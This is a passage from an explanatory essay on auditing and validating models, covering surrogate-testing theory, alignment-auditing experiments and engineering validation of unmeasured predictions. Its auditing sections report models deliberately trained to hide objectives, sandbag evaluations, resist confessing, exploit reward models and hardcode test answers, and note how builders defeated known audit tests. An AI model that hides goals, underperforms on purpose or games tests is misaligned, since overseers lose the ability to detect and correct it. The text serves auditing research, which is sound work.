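The chooser picked w because E[wd] exceeds ε, so the middle term subtracts more than 2ε². The last term adds back at most ε², because w² is never above one. Each round therefore lowers the mean squared difference by more than ε². If the builder starts from h = 0, this difference starts at no more than one, and it can't fall below zero, so there are at most 1/ε² rounds. The corrections may push h below zero or above one, but Trevisan and colleagues prove the same bound for a builder who cuts h off at those limits.

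Suppose half of all requests are medical and half are about chemistry. The full model refuses 20% of the medical requests and 80% of the chemistry ones, while the surrogate refuses 50% of both, so its overall rate is right. With ε = 0.1, the chemistry test gives 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, and the builder raises the surrogate's chemistry rate to 60%. The medical test with a negative sign also gives 0.15, and the builder lowers the medical rate to 40%. The mean squared difference falls from 0.09 to 0.065 and then to 0.04. Both tests now give exactly 0.1, so if the class contains no others, the game ends with each group's rate still off by 20 percentage points. A test that weighted chemistry by 1 and medical by −1 would give 0.2, and the game would continue.

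The bound on the number of rounds does not depend on how complicated the full model is or how many tests are in the class. Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan (2023) point out in *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* that the condition is equivalent to multiaccuracy, a fairness requirement that a predictor be right on average for every group in a given collection.

A surrogate that passes every test can still be wrong on most inputs. As Trevisan and colleagues explain, passing means only that the tests cannot separate the inputs where h is too high from those where it is too low. The final surrogate may also be hard to inspect, because it is a sum of up to 1/ε² corrections, which is 100 for ε = 0.1 and 10,000 for ε = 0.01.

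Another of their proofs uses the order of moves. Suppose the chooser must commit to one weighted average of tests before the builder moves. The builder can group the requests by the value of that average and give each group the full model's mean refusal rate, which brings the result close to zero. So no test announced in advance exposes every simple surrogate. By the min-max theorem, the order doesn't matter when both players can mix their options, so some average of simple surrogates must do well against every test, even when the chooser moves second. In the opening example, averaging the two possible surrogates leaves an error of 0.15 on each group instead of 0.3 on one of them.

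### What the chooser can see

*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) studies how the test changes with the chooser's access to the surrogate. The surrogate is a program that predicts yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a patient will survive for five years, and nature takes the place of the full model. A medical board receives patient files with either the real outcomes or outcomes drawn from the program's probabilities, and tries to tell which it has.

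At the lowest level of access, the board sees only the files. At the next, it also sees the program's prediction for each patient. At both levels, a program about 1/ε² times as large as the tests can pass them. At the third level, the board can also query the program about patients of its own choosing, and at the fourth it can read the code. If each test makes up to q queries, the program that Dwork and colleagues construct grows by a factor of q raised to a power of order 1/ε². For ε = 0.1 that power is of order 100, so the construction is impractical. They also show that, under a plausible assumption about the difficulty of a counting problem on graphs, no construction can avoid roughly this kind of growth for every possible "nature".

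They conclude that auditors need at least query access, because it allows much stronger tests than a file of past predictions does with the same computing power. Someone auditing a surrogate for a language model can also query the full model, which is a further advantage over the medical board, since the board sees only one outcome for each patient.

The bound counts rounds but not the work of finding a test in each round. The simplest method is to try every test in the class on a sample of requests. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 18,000 requests per round are enough to measure a million tests to within 0.05 each, with 95% confidence across 100 rounds. Each round needs fresh requests, because the builder's corrections would otherwise fit the sample, so the total is about 1.8 million. Trying every test is infeasible for a class such as all programs up to 100 bits long, which has more than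 10³⁰ members.

### Rare events in the game

Let A be an event of probability p under D, such as a request for a particular poison. The test for A gives those requests a weight of one and all others a weight of zero. Since f and h can differ by at most one on any request, the result is at most p. If p is at most ε, the chooser cannot use this test to object, even if f and h disagree completely on A.

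With ε = 0.1, the game takes at most 100 rounds, but a test aimed at an event rarer than 10% never catches it. As with the certified average loss, the error within a group can be as large as the overall figure divided by the group's probability. Dwork and colleagues also derive this relation.

Catching complete disagreement on a one-in-a-million event requires ε below one in a million, which raises the bound to 10¹² rounds, or about 32,000 years at one round per second.

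For tests of this kind, the bound is higher than necessary. The builder can correct the whole average error on the event at once instead of moving by ε, which lowers the mean squared difference by at least ε²/p. If every event the chooser names has a probability of at most two in a million, the game ends within two million rounds. Trevisan and colleagues don't state this result, but it follows from the same argument about squared differences. In practice, somebody still has to find up to two million rare events and write a test for each.

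### Weighting the tests towards hazards

The theorem holds for any distribution of inputs, so testers can replace D with a distribution Q that produces hazardous requests more often. If the poison request has a probability of one in a million under D but 20% under Q, complete disagreement on it gives a result of 0.2, which is above the threshold of 0.1, so a hundred rounds are enough again.

To choose Q, the testers need to know roughly where the hazard lies. Suppose they know only that it is somewhere among chemistry questions, which make up 1% of D. Drawing only chemistry questions raises the event's probability from one in a million to one in 10,000, still far below a threshold of ε = 0.1. To exceed ε, they have to narrow their search to a category less than 1/ε times as common as the hazard itself. Here that means less than ten times as common, perhaps questions about one family of toxins.

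The weights also have to add up to one, so with ε = 0.1, fewer than ten separate hazards can each have a probability above 10%. A list of 1,000 hazards with equal weights gives each a probability of 0.1%, so ε has to be below 0.001 and the bound rises to a million rounds. A hazard that nobody thought of usually becomes even less likely under Q than it was under D. Importance-sampling methods for rare outputs can construct a distribution like Q automatically, but only for an output that someone has already named.

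### Human teams against a hidden objective

Most practical audits look for bad behaviour in the full model, f, whereas an audit of a surrogate, h, looks for differences between f and h. A surrogate can therefore pass its audit perfectly when both models share the same hazard. An audit of f can find that hazard without a surrogate.

The best-known experiment is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained a language model to exploit the biases of reward models, which score responses during training, and to conceal this objective. Human teams then investigated the model without knowing what it was hiding. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). One of the techniques, from Marks and colleagues themselves, makes the model write the user's next message instead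 of the assistant's reply, which may reveal what it learned to hide only when speaking as the assistant.

The UK AI Security Institute and its partners ran a harder game, which Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) describe in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, two that sandbagged and three harmless decoys. A blue team of similar size had to identify which ones sandbagged, and could compare them with a weaker model known to be harmless.

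In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to study the models' answers, try different prompts and apply probes, which are simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's activations. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and mistaking all three decoys for sandbaggers. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. It found the sandbagger it had missed but still classified only two of the five correctly, fewer than the 2.5 that random guessing would average.

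Training on a single correct answer restored full performance in every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved harmless models too, so it was more reliable for removing sandbagging than for detecting it.

The decoys help to explain why the two games ended differently. Marks and colleagues' teams had no harmless models to clear, so their success is little evidence of how well they would avoid false alarms. The order of moves was also less favourable to the blue team in the sandbagging game. It formally moved second, but it had developed most of its methods before it received the models. The red team could therefore anticipate many of its tests, and designed the models to defeat methods of that kind.

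### Automated auditors

Human auditors can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes AI agents that repeatedly attempted Marks and colleagues' challenge, with tools for chatting with the model, searching its training data and examining its internals. A single agent solved it 13% of the time. The agents tended to fixate on early hypotheses, and combining the findings of many parallel agents raised the rate to 42%. The developers had also used this game to improve the agents, so these rates may be too high. Another type of agent found seven of ten planted behaviours in a broad search, but a person had to review the many suspicious conversations it produced.

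Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger benchmark from versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, or making up citations about AI safety. They trained in each behaviour using either conversations that demonstrated it or documents that described it. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods, which gave 56 models.

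The auditor, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of every run. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The table gives the success rate for some of the tools, averaged over the models.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |
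| Summaries from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Choosing the opening words of replies, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Having the model write user messages, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |

In the last three rows, a second language model wrote a varied set of prompts for the agent. Without this help, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

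The success rate depended heavily on how the models were trained. It averaged 51.3% across tools for models trained on documents and then on edited, non-revealing answers. For models trained on conversations and then with a method that also penalised confessions, it averaged 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The builders had trained these models on prompts that had previously drawn out confessions. A builder who knows some of the tests can therefore make similar tests less effective, even when the auditor chooses them after the model is fixed.

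Suppose one model in ten has a hidden behaviour like these, and the auditors can check every guess correctly. If an audit with the best tool finds nothing, the probability that the model has one falls from 10% to about 4.5%. At the success rate for the hardest models, it falls only to about 8%. Repeating the audit helps less if the agent keeps missing the same behaviours.

Newer methods try to reduce guessing. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of copies of a model, each with a known behaviour, and trained a small add-on that makes the copies describe what they learned. They then attached the add-on to models with unfamiliar behaviours. It raised the agent's success rate on the 56 benchmark models to 59%, compared with 53% for the best rival in their comparison. The 53% figure comes from an earlier edition of the benchmark, and the current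 best is 58.0%, so the lead may be very small.

They also tried the add-on on an open replica of Marks and colleagues' model, which has 52 planted behaviours. Across 100 general questions, the model reported 16 of them, compared with two without the add-on. It never reported the objective behind them all, which was to maximise reward-model scores. An auditor could have had a long list of correct findings without knowing what the model would do in a new situation.

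Other work compares a suspect model with a reference. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports large gains on the benchmark models trained on documents, but one of its two methods stays near the baseline on those trained on conversations. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) proposes a comparison that needs only ordinary text and a reference model known to be clean, with no description of the behaviour or its trigger. A company may have no such reference for a new model from its own training run. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) instead fine-tunes a small part of the suspect model on a fixed set of examples. In controlled settings, this brought out hidden behaviours without the trigger. Nobody has yet compared this method with other auditing tools.

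### Did interpretable surrogates help?

Auditors can also take ideas from a surrogate's features and test them on the full model. The evidence on whether this helps is mixed. Anthropic found that interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to winning Marks and colleagues' game. On the newer benchmark, Sheshadri and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model.

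They did help in individual cases. One model argued against regulating AI, but only when discussing specific legislation. The agent identified this in one of 16 runs with ordinary chat and in eight of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features for AI governance led the agent to ask about policy. Several other tools did better, including one that generated prompts and succeeded in 15 of 16 runs.

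In another case, the agent missed the right clue in the surrogate. The model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the answers to the test cases. The autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding but never checked for cheating.

The evidence is weaker for deception. In the sandbagging game, Taylor and colleagues tried sparse autoencoders only after they knew which models were sandbagging. The autoencoders looked promising, but they do not count this as strong evidence that the blue team would have won by using them. The probes used during the game correctly flagged one sandbagger but also raised false alarms.

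Lim, Leow and Chia (2026), in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, studied deception in Qwen3-4B. They gave the model a secret word with an instruction to keep it hidden, asked for the word, and counted a refusal to reveal it as deceptive. They traced attribution graphs by hand and found 112 transcoder features related to secrecy and concealment. Suppressing the ten most common features made the model reveal the word in every case where it had withheld it. Strengthening them made the model withhold the word in 21% of the cases where it had revealed it, but also made it reveal the word in half of the cases where it had withheld it.

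These results show that a surrogate's features can influence a behaviour that researchers have already named and provoked. The researchers started from words such as "hidden" and "private", and the model was following an instruction. An auditor looking for deception that nobody requested would not know which words to start from.

A third use of surrogates is to search the part that they fail to reconstruct. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes a test with a shared dictionary of features built from reference models. The researchers planted objectives in two other models, including one to promote a fictional brand of dessert. They subtracted the dictionary's reconstruction from each model's activations and trained a new sparse autoencoder on what was left, which is similar to checking the residual of a reduced heat model. They then ranked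 the features by comparing conversations that showed the objective with harmless ones, and the feature for the planted objective ranked first in all six runs. However, this comparison relied on the researchers already knowing which behaviour to look for.

### Limits of the chooser

A chooser can propose only tests that it can think of, and most experiments give it hints. In *Distill to Detect* (2026), two automated auditors had to find a model's hidden preference, such as one for owls or for Fanta. They were told to look for a preference, but not what it was for. An auditor of a newly trained model gets no such hint. Sheshadri and colleagues observe that even when a tool finds evidence, coming up with the right hypothesis is harder than checking one. Petri's summaries directly described one model's rising enthusiasm over a conversation, but the agents mistook it for flattery.

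The adversary's computing power also matters. Trevisan and colleagues show that, for some full models, tests only moderately larger than the surrogate can expose every surrogate of a given size. A builder may therefore need a surrogate more complex than the tests it has to pass, while interpretability researchers want a simple one. But *Supersimulators* (Dwork and Tankala, 2025) proves that surrogates exist that pass even tests polynomially larger than themselves, if the limit on the size of the tests can vary with the full model. Dwork and colleagues also note that a model can be incorrect in ways that efficient inspection cannot detect.

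Success rates on planted behaviours may not carry over to natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and easily interpreted part of a model, so behaviours that emerge gradually over a long training run could be harder to find. But the benchmark models were also trained not to confess, and a model with an accidental fault would not have had that training, which could make its fault easier to find. Taylor and colleagues likewise say that their sandbaggers may be harder to detect than models that learn to sandbag by accident, because their sandbaggers do not write out reasoning about it that a monitor could read.

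The scoring also gives no credit for finding unforeseen behaviour. Llama 3.3 70B had quirks before any behaviour was planted in it, and Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove them. An agent could find one of these, a real fault that nobody had listed, and the run would still count as a failure unless another of the agent's ten guesses matched the planted behaviour.

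## Predicting a quantity that was never measured

Auditors can run the finished model as often as they like, but engineers often have to predict how a system will behave in conditions they cannot create beforehand, such as how pollution will spread from a factory that has not been built. They know which quantity they need, but nobody has measured it. *Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities* (Oliver, Terejanu and colleagues, 2014) proposes a way to judge such predictions. Here the full model is the physical system itself, and the surrogate is the set of equations that represents it. The method assumes that the engineer has already controlled the numerical error in solving those equations, for instance with goal-oriented estimation, so the remaining error is the difference between the equations and the physical system.

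### Why a good match is not enough

Suppose a heater sends 10 watts through a metal bracket into a cooling plate, and the bracket's thermal resistance is 2 degrees per watt. The model then predicts that the hot end of the bracket is 20 degrees warmer than the plate, but the measured difference is 22 degrees. The engineer could make the model match the measurement by adding a correction of 2 degrees.

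But the goal is to predict the heat entering the plate, which nobody can measure. The plate receives 10 watts, as predicted, if the bracket's resistance is really 2.2, but 11 watts if the heater really gives out 11. The correction fits both cases, so it does not show which heat flow is correct. A perfect match would not have shown this either, because 8 watts and a resistance of 2.5 also give 20 degrees.

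A widely used method from the statisticians Kennedy and O'Hagan adds a statistical term for the difference between a model's output and the observations. Oliver and colleagues object that an unobserved quantity would need its own term, and there are no data to fit or test it.

### Trusted theory with weaker parts inside

Their alternative relies on how engineers usually build physical models. A highly reliable theory, such as the conservation of energy, provides the framework, and less reliable "embedded models" fill the gaps. In simplified notation, the theory is an equation

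T(u, τ) = 0,

where u is the state of the system and τ is something that the theory needs but does not supply, such as the friction in a damper. The engineer approximates τ by an embedded model g and adds an uncertain error term ε:

τ = g(u) + ε.

The measured quantity y and the quantity of interest q both follow from u and τ:

y = Y(u, τ) and q = Q(u, τ).

Since ε affects both y and q, measuring y narrows the range of ε and therefore the prediction of q. In the heater example, the trusted theory is that all the heat entering the bracket leaves through the plate. The engineer treats the resistance and the heater's power as uncertain. The reading of 22 degrees fixes only their product, so the predicted heat flow stays uncertain, as it should. Measuring the heater's electricity use would narrow the prediction.

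The engineer first fits the uncertain parts to data, then tests whether all the available data, including new measurements, are plausible outcomes of the fitted model. How much a disagreement matters depends on the quantity being predicted. In *Computer Predictions with Quantified Uncertainty, Part II*, Oden, Moser and Ghattas (2010) wanted to predict the friction of a turbulent flow on a wall to within 5%, under a stronger pressure gradient than anyone had measured. Adding an error term to their turbulence model changed the prediction by more than 5%, and the version without the term had a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰ given the data. They rejected that version, but noted that this did not validate the other.

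Passing these tests is not enough for Oliver and colleagues, who then check whether the data exercised whatever the prediction depends on. If the prediction is sensitive to a parameter that no measurement constrained, they trust the prediction only when the parameter's value is well known from elsewhere, so the parameter could be the speed of light but not the rate of a poorly understood chemical reaction. They apply the same check to each embedded model and each error term.

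They also check that every embedded model stays within the range where engineers have tested it. For example, the formula for the stress in a beam depends on how far the material stretches at each point. That stretch may be within the tested range even when a storm puts a greater load on the building than any before it.

Someone has to decide which variables define that range. The National Research Council's *Model Validation and Prediction* (2012) gives the example of using drop tests of a basketball, a baseball and a bowling ball, none from above 60 metres, to predict how long a softball takes to fall 100 metres. The softball's size and density lie between those of the other balls, but its surface may be rougher or smoother. The report calls it an open question how to adjust the prediction and its uncertainty for such differences.

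### A spring and a warm damper

Oliver and colleagues work through the example of a mass on a spring with a damper. Newton's second law is the trusted theory. The embedded models are a spring force of −kx and a damping force of −cv, where x is the position, v is the velocity, and k and c are constants. The data are the positions of a mass of 1 and a mass of 2, each measured at the same nine times with an error of about 0.01. The quantity of interest is the maximum velocity of a mass of 5 released from x = 4. The data include no velocities and no measurements of this mass.

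The data come from a simulation in which the damper warms up, so c varies over time. The engineer does not know this, and the example considers three levels of knowledge.

At the first level, the engineer is confident that both formulas are right and only needs to find k and c. Fitting them to the data for a mass of 1 gives k ≈ 2.95, close to the true value of 3, and c ≈ 0.8. The errors are small compared with the movement of the mass. But the model allows only for measurement error, and several readings fall far outside that allowance. Oliver and colleagues score each reading by the probability of a reading at least as implausible, and reject a model if a score falls below a tolerance such as 0.05 or 0.01. At three of the measurement times, the score was about one in a million or less. They ruled out using the model for extrapolation because nobody could say how the unexplained error would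 change for a mass of 5.

At the second level, the engineer suspects the damping formula but does not know what is wrong with it. Treating c as random can widen the predictions until they cover the data. But there is no reason to expect the same spread to be enough for a heavier mass, so Oliver and colleagues still refuse to extrapolate.

At the third level, the engineer has noticed that the damper gets warm, which probably changes the thickness of the fluid inside and therefore c. When the damping is weak, the rate of heating is proportional to ck/m, so a heavier mass should heat the damper more slowly and c should vary less. If that is right, a spread of c wide enough for a mass of 1 is more than wide enough for a mass of 5.

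The engineer can test this idea. When c was treated as random and fitted to the data for a mass of 1, no reading for either mass scored below about 0.4. Fitting the model again with only the data for a mass of 2 reduced the standard deviation of c from about 0.041 to 0.023. Oliver and colleagues accepted the model and predicted the maximum velocity for a mass of 5. The true value was well within the predicted range.

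The engineers at the second and third levels have the same equations, error term and data, but only the engineer at the third level has a reason to expect the error to shrink. That reason rests on a qualitative argument and a comparison of two masses, so it could still fail for a mass of 5.

The example also shows that a prediction can go outside the tested range while its weakest part, the model of the damper, stays inside. With the fitted constants, a mass of 1 reaches a speed of about 5.0 and a mass of 5 only about 2.6, so the damper has already operated at the speeds the new mass reaches.

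The engineer has to specify the quantity of interest before starting these checks, because they involve finding out what it is sensitive to. Someone can later use the same fitted model to calculate the greatest force on the spring, but has to assess that prediction separately. The model cannot predict the highest temperature in the damper, because it does not include temperature.

Oliver and colleagues acknowledge a further limit, the problem of "unknown unknowns". The prediction may depend on a phenomenon that nobody has recognised and that affects none of the measurements. The assessment then cannot detect the omission. They consider experiments on the complete system especially valuable because these offer a chance to notice such a phenomenon.

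### Choosing a test that resembles the prediction

Oliver and colleagues judge whether the tests were relevant after running them. In *Optimal Design of Validation Experiments for the Prediction of Quantities of Interest*, Paquette-Rufiange, Prudhomme and Laforest (2023) choose the test beforehand, by looking for laboratory conditions in which the quantity of interest depends on the model's parameters in much the same way as it does under the conditions being predicted.

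To measure this dependence, they calculate the gradient ∇h, which lists how much an output h changes with each parameter. They then form an influence matrix,

M = E[∇h ∇hᵀ],

where E is the average over the uncertain parameters. From the experiments that a laboratory can run, they choose the one whose matrix is closest to the matrix for the prediction. If the laboratory can't measure the quantity of interest directly, they also compare matrices to decide what to measure, and where or when.

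They test this on a ball fired straight up, with its maximum height as the quantity of interest. In the model under test, air resistance is proportional to speed, which makes it far too weak. A more accurate model stands in for reality. The laboratory can't fire a ball as light as the one in the prediction, so they compare two tests it can carry out. The drag column in the table is calculated from the more accurate model's formula. The last column gives the difference in height between the two models when the ball in the model under test reaches its peak.

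| Conditions | Mass (kg) | Diameter (m) | Launch speed (m/s) | Drag at launch, relative to weight | Error in height (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 0.05 | 0.01 | 100 | 45% | 80–110 |
| Test with the same Reynolds number | 2.5 | 0.05 | 20 | 0.9% | below 0.5 |
| Test chosen by influence matrix | 1.0 | 0.10 | 100 | 220% | 280–310 |

Engineers often choose a test that matches the Reynolds number, which describes the type of flow around an object. Here it depends on diameter times speed, which is the same in the first two rows. The drag force is also the same, about 0.22 newtons, but the test ball is 50 times heavier, so drag hardly slows it. The model would probably pass this test, although its prediction is wrong by about 100 metres. In the third row, drag matters at least as much as in the prediction, and the model would probably fail.

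The designed test gives the right verdict but overstates the error in the prediction by a factor of about three. Paquette-Rufiange and colleagues warn that their method does not guarantee a correct verdict. One reason for caution is that they calculate the matrices from the model under test, so a force missing from the model cannot influence the choice of test.

The best test also depends on which quantity someone has chosen to predict. In a second example, that quantity is the average concentration of a pollutant in one of two parts of a river. The choice of part changes where to release a trial dose upstream and where to take the measurement. Neither concentration needs to have been measured before, but a test designed to predict one may be of little use for predicting the other.

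### What allows the extrapolation

Moser, Terejanu and colleagues (2012) explain in *Validating the Prediction of Unobserved Quantities*, an earlier report by the same group as Oliver and colleagues, that engineers extrapolate the reliable theory and keep the embedded models within their tested range. Newton's second law applies to the mass of 5 as much as to the mass of 1. The evidence for it comes from experiments on many other objects, so it doesn't depend on the eighteen readings in the example. In models of fluids and solids, the reliable theory is the conservation of mass, momentum and energy. Similarly, the bound from the residual and the stability constant covers unlisted outputs only when the equation itself holds.

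Oreskes and colleagues argued that nobody can validate a numerical model of a natural system. A false model can make true predictions, so agreement with data never proves a model true. Moser and colleagues accept this but aim only to judge whether the model is accurate enough for one purpose. Newtonian mechanics is false as a complete theory, yet engineers rightly rely on it to design bridges.

The trusted knowledge is also a weakness because nobody checks it again in this procedure. Oliver and colleagues say the process may fail to detect an error in it.

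### The Sleipner A platform

Even a sound theory does not prevent failure when a computation applies it badly. On 23 August 1991, the concrete base of Sleipner A, a Norwegian gas platform, sank in a fjord near Stavanger while its builders were lowering it in the water. *Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000) puts the total loss at about $700 million.

The designers had divided the structure into 23,000 finite elements. The Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (1991) reports the findings of Statoil, the platform's operator. The computed shear forces were only 53% of the correct values where the structure failed, in a wall of a small triangular cell between the main cells. SINTEF, a Norwegian research organisation that advised the investigators, blamed the failure on this error combined with poorly anchored reinforcement.

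The method for estimating the wall's strength was also wrong. Collins and colleagues report that, under the design code's rules, the wall would fail at the water pressure found at a depth of 120 metres. It had to withstand the pressure at 70 metres, or 105 with the intended safety factor, but failed at about 65. A more detailed analysis after the accident put the failure depth at 62 metres.

The design software could check several thousand locations under several hundred combinations of loads, and it flagged critical ones for engineers to examine by hand. It did not flag the ends of these walls because it had underestimated the force there and overestimated the strength, and a longer list of locations would not have corrected either error.

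The first mistake was made in solving the trusted equations, and a goal-oriented error estimate for the shear force at the ends of the walls might have exposed it. But someone would first have had to choose that force as an output, and the results gave no reason to do so. The estimate could not have exposed the second mistake, which was in the strength formula, an embedded model, and not in the equations themselves. Statoil's investigators also concluded that correct forces alone would not have led to a correct design, because the joint between the walls needed its own detailed analysis.

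After the accident, the engineers designed the replacement by hand instead of waiting for corrected software. They used the methods that an earlier generation had used for the first platforms of this type, and completed the base in 1993.

### A theory for trained networks

The equations for a network's layers hold for every input, but applying them to a new input means running the network. A theory comparable to Newton's second law would have to be simpler than the network and still rule out some of the ways it might behave on untried inputs. Researchers disagree about whether mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain networks through their internal workings, can provide such a theory.

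*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues that predicting a model's behaviour in new situations is difficult, and "arguably impossible", without understanding its internals. On this view, researchers who know how a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards) works inside the model can anticipate other ways for users to bypass those safeguards. Understanding the mechanism of a hidden backdoor could similarly help them predict when the model will misbehave, even if no test included the trigger.

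*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) provides some experimental support. In one of its five tasks, a language model has to say whether an item's price lies between two limits. Earlier work had located the variables the model uses to compare the price with the limits. Huang and colleagues changed details that should not matter, such as replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign, and tried to predict which answers would be correct.

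Their best method runs the model on the changed prompt, copies the internal variable into runs on familiar prompts, and checks whether the model still gives the same answer. If it does, the known mechanism is probably at work and the answer is probably right. They scored methods by AUC-ROC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Their method improved the average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier methods, and the advantage was clearest on the changed prompts.

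This resembles checking whether an embedded model is still within its tested range. But the researchers specified the task and the outcome, a correct answer, in advance, and they have to run the model on each new prompt. The method can therefore flag unreliable answers as they appear, but it can't forecast what the model will do with a prompt nobody has sent.

Li and colleagues came closer to such a forecast with the attention patterns of their small transformers. They compare their goal to the tolerances engineers specify for a well-understood instrument to indicate where it may fail.

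Their experiments also support the doubters. The models had to judge whether brackets were balanced, and all were at least 99% accurate on familiar data. On new sequences, some one-layer models accepted any that began with an opening bracket. They could not have been using this rule on familiar data, where it gives the wrong answer for half of the unbalanced sequences. Li and colleagues suspect that the models learned the rule early in training and later learned to suppress it, but only on familiar data. A researcher studying those data could explain every answer and still miss the part of the network that controls the answers on new sequences.

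In one study, researchers disabled attention heads and found that the effects on familiar data were only weakly correlated with the effects on new data, so they questioned how robust such causal findings are. An experimentally confirmed mechanism may therefore be a poor guide in new conditions, whereas Newton's second law does not have to be confirmed again for each mass.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes a split among interpretability researchers. An ambitious camp hopes for a full explanatory theory, while a pragmatic camp mostly wants interventions for particular cases. The paper expects a theory of how networks learn to come partly from efforts to explain what interpretability researchers discover. But it notes that people invented deep learning because some functions, such as recognising a cat from pixel values, are very hard to write down mathematically.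 A theory of learning could succeed without giving a short description of what one trained network will do with a new input.

Current accounts of language models resemble the second level of knowledge in the damper example. Researchers can measure how much an account leaves out, as Ameisen and colleagues did with the error terms in their attribution graphs, but they can't say how the unexplained part will change on unfamiliar prompts. In the scrambled request for password-stealing software, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, which suggests that the unexplained part can grow. To reach the third level, researchers would need a reason to expect it to stay small, and would have to test that expectation on prompts increasingly unlike the familiar ones. Even then, they would need to name the behaviour they wanted to predict before they could check whether those tests were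 relevant to it.
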